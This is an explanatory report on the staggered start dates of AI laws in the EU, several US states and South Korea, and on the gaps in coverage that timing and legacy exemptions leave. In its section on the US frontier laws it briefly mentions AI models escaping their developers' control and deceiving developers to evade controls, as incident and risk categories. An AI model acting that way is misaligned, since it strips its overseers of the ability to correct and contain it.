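# The order in which AI laws phase in their duties, and the risks left uncovered in the meantime

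## What a phased AI law consists of

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence seldom start all their rules on the same day. The European Union's AI Act, which covers uses as different as exam scoring, policing and chatbots, entered into force in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for makers of large models in August 2025, but its rules for software that sorts job applicants start only in December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Illinois's law on the most powerful AI models takes effect in January 2027, but its requirement that large developers undergo an outside audit starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

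Lawyers call this phased or staggered application. Its drawback is that, for a time, lawmakers have identified a harm and written a rule against it, but nobody has to obey the rule yet.

### Four dates in the life of a law

Adoption is when the legislature settles the text, which can take several steps. According to European Sources Online, a documentation service, the European Parliament endorsed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, the Council (the ministers of the member states) followed on 21 May, and both signed it on 13 June. The Act was published on 12 July. None of these steps imposed any duties on companies.

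Entry into force usually comes on the twentieth day after publication, which for the AI Act was 1 August 2024. *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) about one of its own regulations, explains that a regulation in force has legal effects but is not necessarily mandatory yet. Some of those effects concern public bodies. For example, the Commission holds most of its powers to update the details of the AI Act for five years from 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 without interrupting that period, and postponed some of the Act's most demanding rules.

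A duty's application date is the day it starts to bind the people it covers, and one law can have several such dates. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which sets these dates for the EU AI Act, now lists seven, from February 2025 to August 2028.

A phased law also has a first day on which an authority can penalise a breach, which can fall long after the application date. The Act's original bans applied from February 2025, but the European Commission puts the start of enforcement in August 2026, an enforcement lag of eighteen months. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, traces the lag to the Act's drafting. Article 113 brought the bans forward but left the chapter on investigations at the default date. The chapter on penalties started early, but for AI systems it only required national governments to write rules on fines. The Commission's own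 guidelines had suggested that enforcement would begin in August 2025.

A ban has some force even before its penalties apply. *Recital 179* of the EU's AI Act, one of the numbered reasons given at the start of the law, explains the timetable partly by saying that starting the bans early should have an effect on other procedures, "such as in civil law". Someone suing a company in 2025 could, in principle, point to the ban even though no regulator could yet issue a fine.

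American statutes tend to set one "effective date" for both entry into force and application, then name the duties that start later, as Illinois did. The fourth date also matters in Illinois, where only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Four kinds of duty

A prohibition forbids a practice outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An employer that uses such software complies by switching it off, which takes little preparation. Some bans are harder to comply with. The newest, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the Digital Omnibus, it covers "nudification" apps and also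 general image tools whose makers could foresee such output and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company selling an image generator therefore has to work out which safeguards are adequate, which is a form of risk management.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Disclosure duties can overlap with duties to act. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a duty to implement the framework as well as publish it, though the developer still writes the framework by which others will judge it.

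A risk-management duty obliges a company to assess a risk and reduce it. The standard example is *Article 9* of the AI Act (European Commission edition), which covers systems the Act calls high-risk. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, revise the estimate with data gathered after sale, and adopt measures against them. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't quantify acceptable risk, and companies look to technical standards for guidance. A company could meet a bare disclosure duty by honestly describing a badly biased product, but Article 9 would also require it to reduce the bias.

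A verification duty requires a company to let an independent party check its compliance. The clearest example is the annual audit in Illinois, which has no equivalent in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit with laws that rely on developer-written documents and self-reported compliance.

### Whom the laws bind

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software or a town hall that runs a chatbot, uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act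 Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers providers that supply the EU market from anywhere in the world.

The US state laws on powerful models use another term, frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as an entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of the heavier duties fall only on a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes the same division in the Illinois law. A company becomes a frontier developer when the training run begins, possibly months before any customer sees the model, whereas it becomes a provider under the EU Act by supplying an AI system or model.

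The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, which determine what providers and deployers must do. The top tier is banned practices. The second is high-risk systems, which carry the risk-management duty. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that includes hiring, education, credit and border control, or because it is a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). Limited-risk systems mainly face labelling and similar transparency rules, for instance for deepfakes. Most AI falls into the last tier, which carries little or no obligation. The Act treats general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many kinds of task, separately. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes them as regulated by capability, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

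### A CV-screening tool, date by date

Suppose that a company in Ghent sells a program that reads CVs, scores them against a job description and shows recruiters the twenty best. Such programs are common. The European Commission uses a very similar tool as an example of a high-risk system and warns that it could rank women or disabled candidates low, or drop them altogether. The tool is high-risk even if the recruiter can override the ranking, because the scores are still the main input to the decision. The company is the provider, and an employer that uses the program is a deployer.

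When the Parliament and the Council signed the Act in June 2024, the company's lawyers could read the final wording, and the program went on ranking people as before. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. From that day the sales team could truthfully tell customers that EU law regulated this sort of software, but the Act did not yet require anyone to look for bias in it. At that time, the Article 9 duty was due to start on 2 August 2026.

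The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply, and postponed them to 2 December 2027, forty months after the Act entered into force. In the meantime, the company and its customers have had only limited duties under the Act. Since February 2025 they have had a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, which the Omnibus softened. They must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

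Legally, the first penalty could follow immediately in December 2027, because authorities have had the power since August 2026 to enforce whatever rules apply. The third and fourth dates therefore coincide for this product. In practice, a fine also requires a working national authority, and the EU's lawmakers cited delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for the postponement.

The high-risk rules will not apply to the program if the company lawfully sells its first copy before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design. A program intended for use by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Even when the rules do apply, no outside inspector will have to examine the program, because within Annex III the Act currently provides for independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

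So a candidate whom the program unfairly marks down in December 2026 has no high-risk duty to rely on, even though the AI Act has been in force for twenty-eight months and lists hiring software as high-risk. Other law may help her. In its overview of the Act, the Commission says existing legislation gives some protection but too little for the particular problems AI raises.

### Timing gaps and scope gaps

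The candidate has fallen into a timing gap, meaning that her harm is within the law's aims but the duty meant to prevent it does not yet apply or no authority can yet enforce it. Her case is the simplest form, in which the duty has not started. The second form occurred between February 2025 and August 2026, when the bans already applied to companies but regulators could not act against those that ignored them. The third form is the legacy exemption, which frees systems already on the market from a new duty. From December 2027, a job-seeker could meet two programs that do the same work in the same way, with only one subject to Article 9 because they went on sale at different times.

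A scope gap is a harm that the law will not cover even when all its duties apply. For example, the Ghent company might also sell a cheaper program that doesn't rank candidates and only copies the contents of CVs into a searchable database. The Commission's examples put such a tool outside the high-risk rules, on the ground that it performs a narrow procedural task with no material effect on who gets hired. If the program misreads a candidate's foreign diploma, so that she never turns up in a recruiter's search, Article 9 will not protect her even after all the law's duties apply.

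The rules for the most powerful models also have gaps in scope. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the rules for general-purpose models largely do not cover problems with such a model inside a laboratory. In Illinois, a frontier model developer with revenue of $400 million does not have to hire an auditor in 2028, or in any later year until its revenue passes the threshold.

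Lawmakers can close a timing gap by keeping to the calendar or shortening it, but a scope gap needs a new rule. The distinction is less clear when a legacy exemption has no end date, as with the Ghent program when private employers use it. The timing gap then lasts for as long as the company leaves the design unchanged.

### Why lawmakers phase their laws at all

AI laws phase in their duties partly because companies need time to prepare. A firm that has never documented its training data or tested for bias cannot do so immediately, and the Omnibus gave makers of generative AI already on the market four extra months to start marking their output as artificial. Regulators also need staff and legal powers, so the Act's rules on governance bodies started a year before its general application date. Technical standards take time to write too. The EU relies on harmonised standards, which are European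 technical standards that give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance, and most of those for high-risk systems are still unfinished. The European Commission also says that a gradual start lets it learn from the first rules before the later ones apply.

These reasons concern readiness and have little to do with the severity of harm. Recital 179 cites the gravity of the risk only for the bans, which lawmakers brought forward because they considered the banned uses unacceptable. They also started the rules for general-purpose models early, citing the speed at which the technology was advancing and spreading.

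## The order in which AI laws now start their duties

By early December 2026, five of the EU AI Act's seven application dates have passed, and California's law on frontier models has been in effect for eleven months. New AI laws take effect in New York, Illinois and Colorado on 1 January 2027. The table shows when each kind of duty begins under these laws and under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect almost all at once in January 2026. "Own framework" means that a developer must follow a safety framework it wrote itself, which is a weaker duty than the one in Article 9 of the EU Act.

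| Law | Prohibitions | Disclosure duties | Risk-management duties | Verification duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 February 2025; further bans 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models; 2 August 2026 for chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2025 for models with systemic risk; 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products | With the high-risk duties, for some biometric systems and some products |
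| California SB 53 | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 (own framework) | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (own framework) | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | 1 January 2027; safety framework 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 (own framework) | 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | 1 January 2027 | None | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | None | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | None compulsory |

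### The European Union's seven dates

In the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, the AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and the Digital Omnibus 8 July 2026. Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

Article 113 of the AI Act sets a general application date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The Omnibus kept that date and rewrote the exceptions. Under one of them, the articles that amend other EU laws, such as the one on civil aviation, have applied since 27 July 2026, though this matters little to most companies.

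The original bans came first, on 2 February 2025. They forbid manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty, and social scoring that leads to unfair treatment. They also forbid using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and building face-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV. Emotion recognition at work and school is banned too, as are using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion and, with exceptions, live face recognition by the police in public places.

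The rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

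Article 55 adds four duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

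Article 55 imposes a risk-management duty. A provider that honestly reported that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but did nothing about the danger, would still breach it. The article doesn't require providers to publish anything, and incident reports go to officials. Its main weakness is that it only loosely defines how much mitigation is enough. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and they do not bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The Commission also could not fine model providers for the first year.

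On the general date, 2 August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply:

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.
- Providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers of permitted emotion-recognition or biometric categorisation systems must tell the people exposed to them.
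- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

All four duties concern where content comes from or what a person is dealing with. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice satisfies Article 50 if its users know it is a chatbot. The Omnibus initially leaves the details of how to mark and label content to codes of practice. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may set common rules itself.

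On 2 December 2026, the new bans on AI-made sexual images began to apply, and the grace period for older generative systems to start marking their output ended.

### What the EU has left until 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Section 2 contains the requirements for the systems, including Article 9 and rules on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Section 3 sets out what providers and deployers must do.

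The Omnibus postponed Section 1, which contains the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. Some duties elsewhere in the Act depend on that classification but formally started in August 2026. Article 73, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and it is in a later chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone. On a plain reading, though, no hiring or credit-scoring program can be high-risk until December 2027, so the reporting duty does not yet cover anything.

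Section 3 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make a decision about them, so for hiring software the Act's disclosure and risk-management duties start on the same day.

Several supporting documents are due only shortly before the duties they explain. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin, to publish guidance, including a template, on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. By 1 August 2027 it must explain how the Act fits with existing product-safety law. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt legal acts specifying which of the Act's requirements may be limited for products whose own safety law already gives equal protection. Makers of such products therefore may not know the final extent of their duties until a year before those duties apply.

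Companies can prepare early for the high-risk duties. Checking a program for bias often requires sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law generally restricts. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Strict conditions apply, including deleting the data once the bias is corrected. Lawmakers intended providers to use this permission before the high-risk duties start. The maker of a CV-screening program may therefore lawfully test it for bias in this way now, a year before the Act requires it to.

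The later date, August 2028, applies to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most of the Act's outside checks will happen through the inspection systems that already exist for these products. Independent assessment bodies that inspect such products can also assess the AI if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer can still assess itself, without an outside inspector, if the product's own safety law allows this for those who follow harmonised standards and the standards also cover the AI requirements.

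The Omnibus moved industrial machinery out of this arrangement and into the group of products that the AI Act regulates only indirectly. It obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and those requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028.

### California and New York start with publication

The American frontier laws are much narrower. California, New York and Illinois all aim at catastrophic risk, which they define in nearly identical words as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

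- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Unfair hiring and misleading chatbots fall outside all three laws.

California's SB 53 came first, with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its framework, transparency and incident-reporting duties have no later start dates. The text in AGORA requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer applies when a model reaches them, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer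 must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The statute does not specify the thresholds themselves.

All frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. For the smaller ones, this is a short document that gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Most of that would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part.

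Each large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This is the only regular disclosure that covers models customers may never see. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them.

A California developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require harm to have happened already, such as a death or injury after someone stole a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A dangerous near miss without deception would therefore often go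 unreported.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, when all its duties begin together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act has two levels of duties, as California's law does. The law firm Davis Polk lists the framework as a duty for large developers, and transparency and incident reports as duties for every frontier developer.

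New York's law differs from California's in three notable ways. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. A framework written for California might therefore be too vague for New York. Developers must also report an incident within 72 hours, a period that can begin as soon as they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Finally, the law has a dedicated supervisor, a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

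### Which Illinois duties wait until 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Lawyers agree that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the audit requirement starts a year later, but their summaries differ on which other duties start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the safety framework and the audit in that year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) puts "certain obligations", including the audit, in 2028. American Legal Blogger lists transparency reporting and audits for 2028, which would leave far fewer duties in force in 2027.

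The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports Davis Wright Tremaine's reading. Section 99 puts the whole Act into effect on 1 January 2027, so a duty starts later only if its own wording sets a later date. The framework in Section 10(a) and the audit in Section 10(d) have such wording and start in 2028. Section 10(c), which covers the transparency reports, sets no date, so they start in 2027.

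| Illinois duty | Section | Whom it binds | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | 10(c) | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Regular summary of risks from internal use | 10(e) | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report within 72 hours | 15(c) | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Annual disclosure statement and fee | 18 | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
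| Whistleblower protections | 20 | All frontier developers; an anonymous internal channel at large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | 10(a) | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit every year | 10(d) | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company becomes large, if later |

The mistake is easy to make because Section 10, headed "Frontier AI framework", also covers the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the audit. From January 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, but Illinois won't require a framework for another year.

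In practice, few large developers should be without a framework before the 2028 duty begins. California uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as Illinois, so any company that Illinois counts as large should already have published a framework in California. That framework also appears to meet Illinois's definition, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on the 2028 duty. Illinois's penalty section applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own" framework, so the state's Attorney General could argue in 2027 that a company had broken a framework it wrote for California. Nobody has tested that reading, since the Act has yet to take effect.

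For the same reason, the framework's later date does the public little harm, but the audit's matters more. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard already, because leading developers operate in all three states. Only Illinois adds an outside auditor. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. It gets access to the unredacted versions of what the developer published. Its report must assess whether the developer substantially complied, list material deviations and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

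The audit covers only compliance with Section 10, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported its incidents on time, as Section 15 requires, or treated whistleblowers properly under Section 20. The Act requires developers to hire an auditor each year from January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public might not see the results until late that year or afterwards.

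Illinois also requires registration. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contact people but doesn't describe the models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Some information will reach the public later than it reaches officials. All three states exempt individual incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws and will publish anonymised totals instead. These publications are due to start from 1 January 2027 in California and 1 January 2028 in New York, while Illinois has until 1 January 2029 to publish its first.

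### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado regulates everyday decisions that the frontier laws leave out. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaced an earlier Colorado law on "high-risk" AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although the firm warned in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

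The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The developer must tell each deployer the software's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and must provide instructions for monitoring and human review. The deployer must tell people that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough.

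If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and the software's role in the decision. The person can then ask for instructions on correcting wrong data and for a human review of the decision. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the software's output. Employers and other deployers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could let a company that rejects thousands of applicants by software avoid many reviews.

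The right to review goes beyond disclosure, but it helps only one person at a time and only after a bad result. The bill does not require developers or deployers to test the software for bias or to reduce any bias they find. The duty to describe "known" limitations may even discourage testing, since a developer that never tests for bias has no known bias to report. The bill does leave existing discrimination law in place and sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer.

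According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Attorney General has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what the explanations must contain. The duties begin the same day, so companies could receive the final rules on the day they have to start following them. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the current budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

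Several groups are wholly or partly exempt, including medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, many health-care providers (except when they act as employers), and insurers that already follow the state's rules on algorithms.

### South Korea's single start

South Korea instead brought nearly all of its AI Basic Act into effect at once, on 22 January 2026, a year after promulgating it. Since then, companies have had to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and health care, and to label generated output. Providers of high-impact AI have also had to manage its risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. Developers of the largest models, those above a computing threshold set by decree, have had to assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life.

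On paper, Korea's AI duties started together, so job applicants were covered by both the notice and risk-management duties from the same day. The government softened the effect by promising to hold back fines for at least a year.

### How far "disclosure first" fits

People usually describe AI laws as requiring disclosure first and risk management later, which fits the American frontier laws fairly well. California and New York begin with published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Illinois begins with transparency and incident reports and adds its audit a year later. The duty to follow their own frameworks does make companies act, but a developer can meet it easily by writing an undemanding framework.

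Of the four American laws, only Illinois's has a second stage of duties for companies. California will publish annual recommendations on whether to update its definitions of frontier models and developers, and its legislature noted that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. Neither commits the state to adding a risk-management or verification duty. Colorado's law also has no later stage beyond its notices and explanations. Unless the legislatures pass something new, harms that these laws leave to disclosure in 2027 will still be left to disclosure in 2030, so most of what looks like a timing gap in the United States is a gap in what the laws cover.

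The EU's record is more mixed. Article 55 has required the makers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risk since August 2025, a year before Article 50 required chatbots to identify themselves. It also took effect five months before California's SB 53, so a company selling such a model in both places had a legal duty in the EU to reduce its dangers before it had one in California to publish how it handled them. The EU's documentation rules for models began on the same day as Article 55, so the makers of the most capable models had to start documenting them and mitigating their risks at the same time.

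The order varies for other products. Most chatbots and image generators face the Article 50 duties but never face a risk-management duty under the Act unless someone puts them to a high-risk or banned use. Hiring and credit software faces almost no specific duties until December 2027, when disclosure and risk-management duties start together. If the company in Ghent adds its own chatbot to its website to answer candidates' questions, the Act already requires it to make clear to them that they are talking to a machine. But for another year, the Act won't require it to tell them that another machine is ranking their CVs.

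## Legacy exemptions and delayed penalties

A legal duty can change little when it first applies if existing systems are exempt or enforcement starts later. The EU AI Act has had both problems, and penalties have also lagged behind duties in South Korea and Colorado.

### What Article 111 exempts

Article 111 of the AI Act deals with AI that was already on the market when a duty began. Its four clauses, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended law, set these dates:

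| Clause | What it covers | On the market or in use before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111(1) | AI components of the EU's large databases, such as the Visa Information System | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| 111(2) | High-risk systems for private users | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| 111(2) | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | 2 August 2030 |
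| 111(3) | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| 111(4) | Generative systems that must mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The clause on general-purpose models matters less as time passes because it protects only older models, and only until next August. Models first released after 2 August 2025 had to comply at once. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* pointed out that, as a side effect, a company that released a modified version of an older model could face lawsuits while the original developer stayed protected.

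Article 111 originally left out chatbots and image generators that were on sale before August 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act* noted that lawyers could read the omission as covering those systems immediately or as exempting them for good. The Digital Omnibus settled the question by giving older generative systems a four-month grace period, which makes sense only if the duty to mark output covers them. The grace period applied to nothing else in Article 50. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, says the law firm Morgan Lewis advised that companies publishing deepfakes have had to disclose them since 2 August.

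High-risk systems for private users are the only group with no final deadline. The exemption does not cover the Act's bans, so an employer that bought emotion-recognition software in 2023 can't keep using it on its staff. But Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes the employer using a program as well as the company selling it. On a plain reading, the high-risk rules therefore don't require an employer with an exempt program to tell candidates that software is helping to judge them.

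The European Commission's *Recital 177* gives legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and continuity for people already using these systems as the original reasons for the legacy exemptions. It justifies the 2030 deadline for public bodies by the need for public accountability. The Omnibus did not change that deadline, so the extra time for public bodies with Annex III systems has shrunk from four years to 32 months.

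Hogan Lovells found these reasons unconvincing. EU product safety law normally sets a later date after which nobody may sell products that don't comply, and the AI Act does roughly this for general-purpose models. The firm saw no clear reason to treat high-risk systems more gently, since lawmakers had singled them out as dangerous.

### How one early sale exempts later copies

Under Recital 39 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same "type and model" with no extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. Article 111 does not address these continued sales. A recital is not binding by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles.

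Suppose a rival of the company in Ghent finishes a CV-screening program in the autumn of 2027 and sells the first copy to a supermarket chain on 1 November. Under the original timetable, the cut-off and the start of the duties were both 2 August 2026, so the rival would have had to assess the program's risks, test it and document it before that sale. Under the new timetable, the sale comes 31 days before the cut-off, so the program is exempt as long as its design doesn't change, and so is any copy a bank buys in 2031.

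A third company that first sells a very similar program in January 2028 must comply in full, and job-seekers could not easily tell which of the two programs had scored them. If the rival also sells to city councils, its version for them must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months and moved the legacy exemption's cut-off with them. Every system first sold in those sixteen months can now stay outside the rules permanently, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. *Opinion on the proposed “Digital Omnibus on AI” Regulation* (January 2026), a summary of the data protection authorities' objections by the law firm Abreu Advogados, noted that the proposal would move the cut-off.

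The exempt group grew even more for regulated products. The original cut-off for all high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, although the duties for Annex I products were due to start a year later. A medical device with an AI safety component, first sold in March 2027, would have had to meet the Act's requirements from August 2027. The cut-off for Annex I products is now August 2028, which exempts another two years' worth of them. The exempt products are still subject to their own sector's safety law.

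Nobody has yet tested the details of recital 39. It uses the language of physical goods, such as "unit", which is an odd word for software that a company runs on its own servers for all its customers. The first sale must also be lawful, so one could argue that a program that broke discrimination law in 2027 never qualified for the exemption.

The meaning of a first sale could also cause disputes. The Act defines placing on the market as first supplying a system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how developers give selected corporate customers "private previews" of new versions, and how unclear it is when such testing counts as placing on the market. Developers would usually prefer that it didn't count, because placing a system on the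 market triggers the Act's duties. But in the autumn of 2027, a company selling hiring software would want a preview to count, because that would secure the exemption.

### The incentive to launch early and freeze the design

Critics warned about the exemption before the Omnibus passed. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called it "a loophole" that would encourage companies to launch the riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, expected companies to rush systems to market before the end of 2027. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave hiring software as an example of a system that could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

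These are predictions from people who opposed the delay. The legal advice companies receive is better evidence that the incentive is real. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to record their system's design before the cut-off, including its training methods, decision thresholds and sample inputs, so they can later show which design is exempt. After the cut-off, it recommends reviewing every planned change, even minor ones, in case the change ends the exemption. This is sensible advice for a client, but it means a company must weigh each improvement against the cost of complying with the Act.

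The exemption could deter the improvements the law is meant to encourage. If the supermarket's program turns out in 2029 to mark down women who have taken career breaks, the company could retrain it on better data, but that might count as a significant change and bring the whole program under the Act. Discrimination law gives the company a reason to fix the fault, but to keep the exemption it could leave the program alone and hope that no rejected candidate sues.

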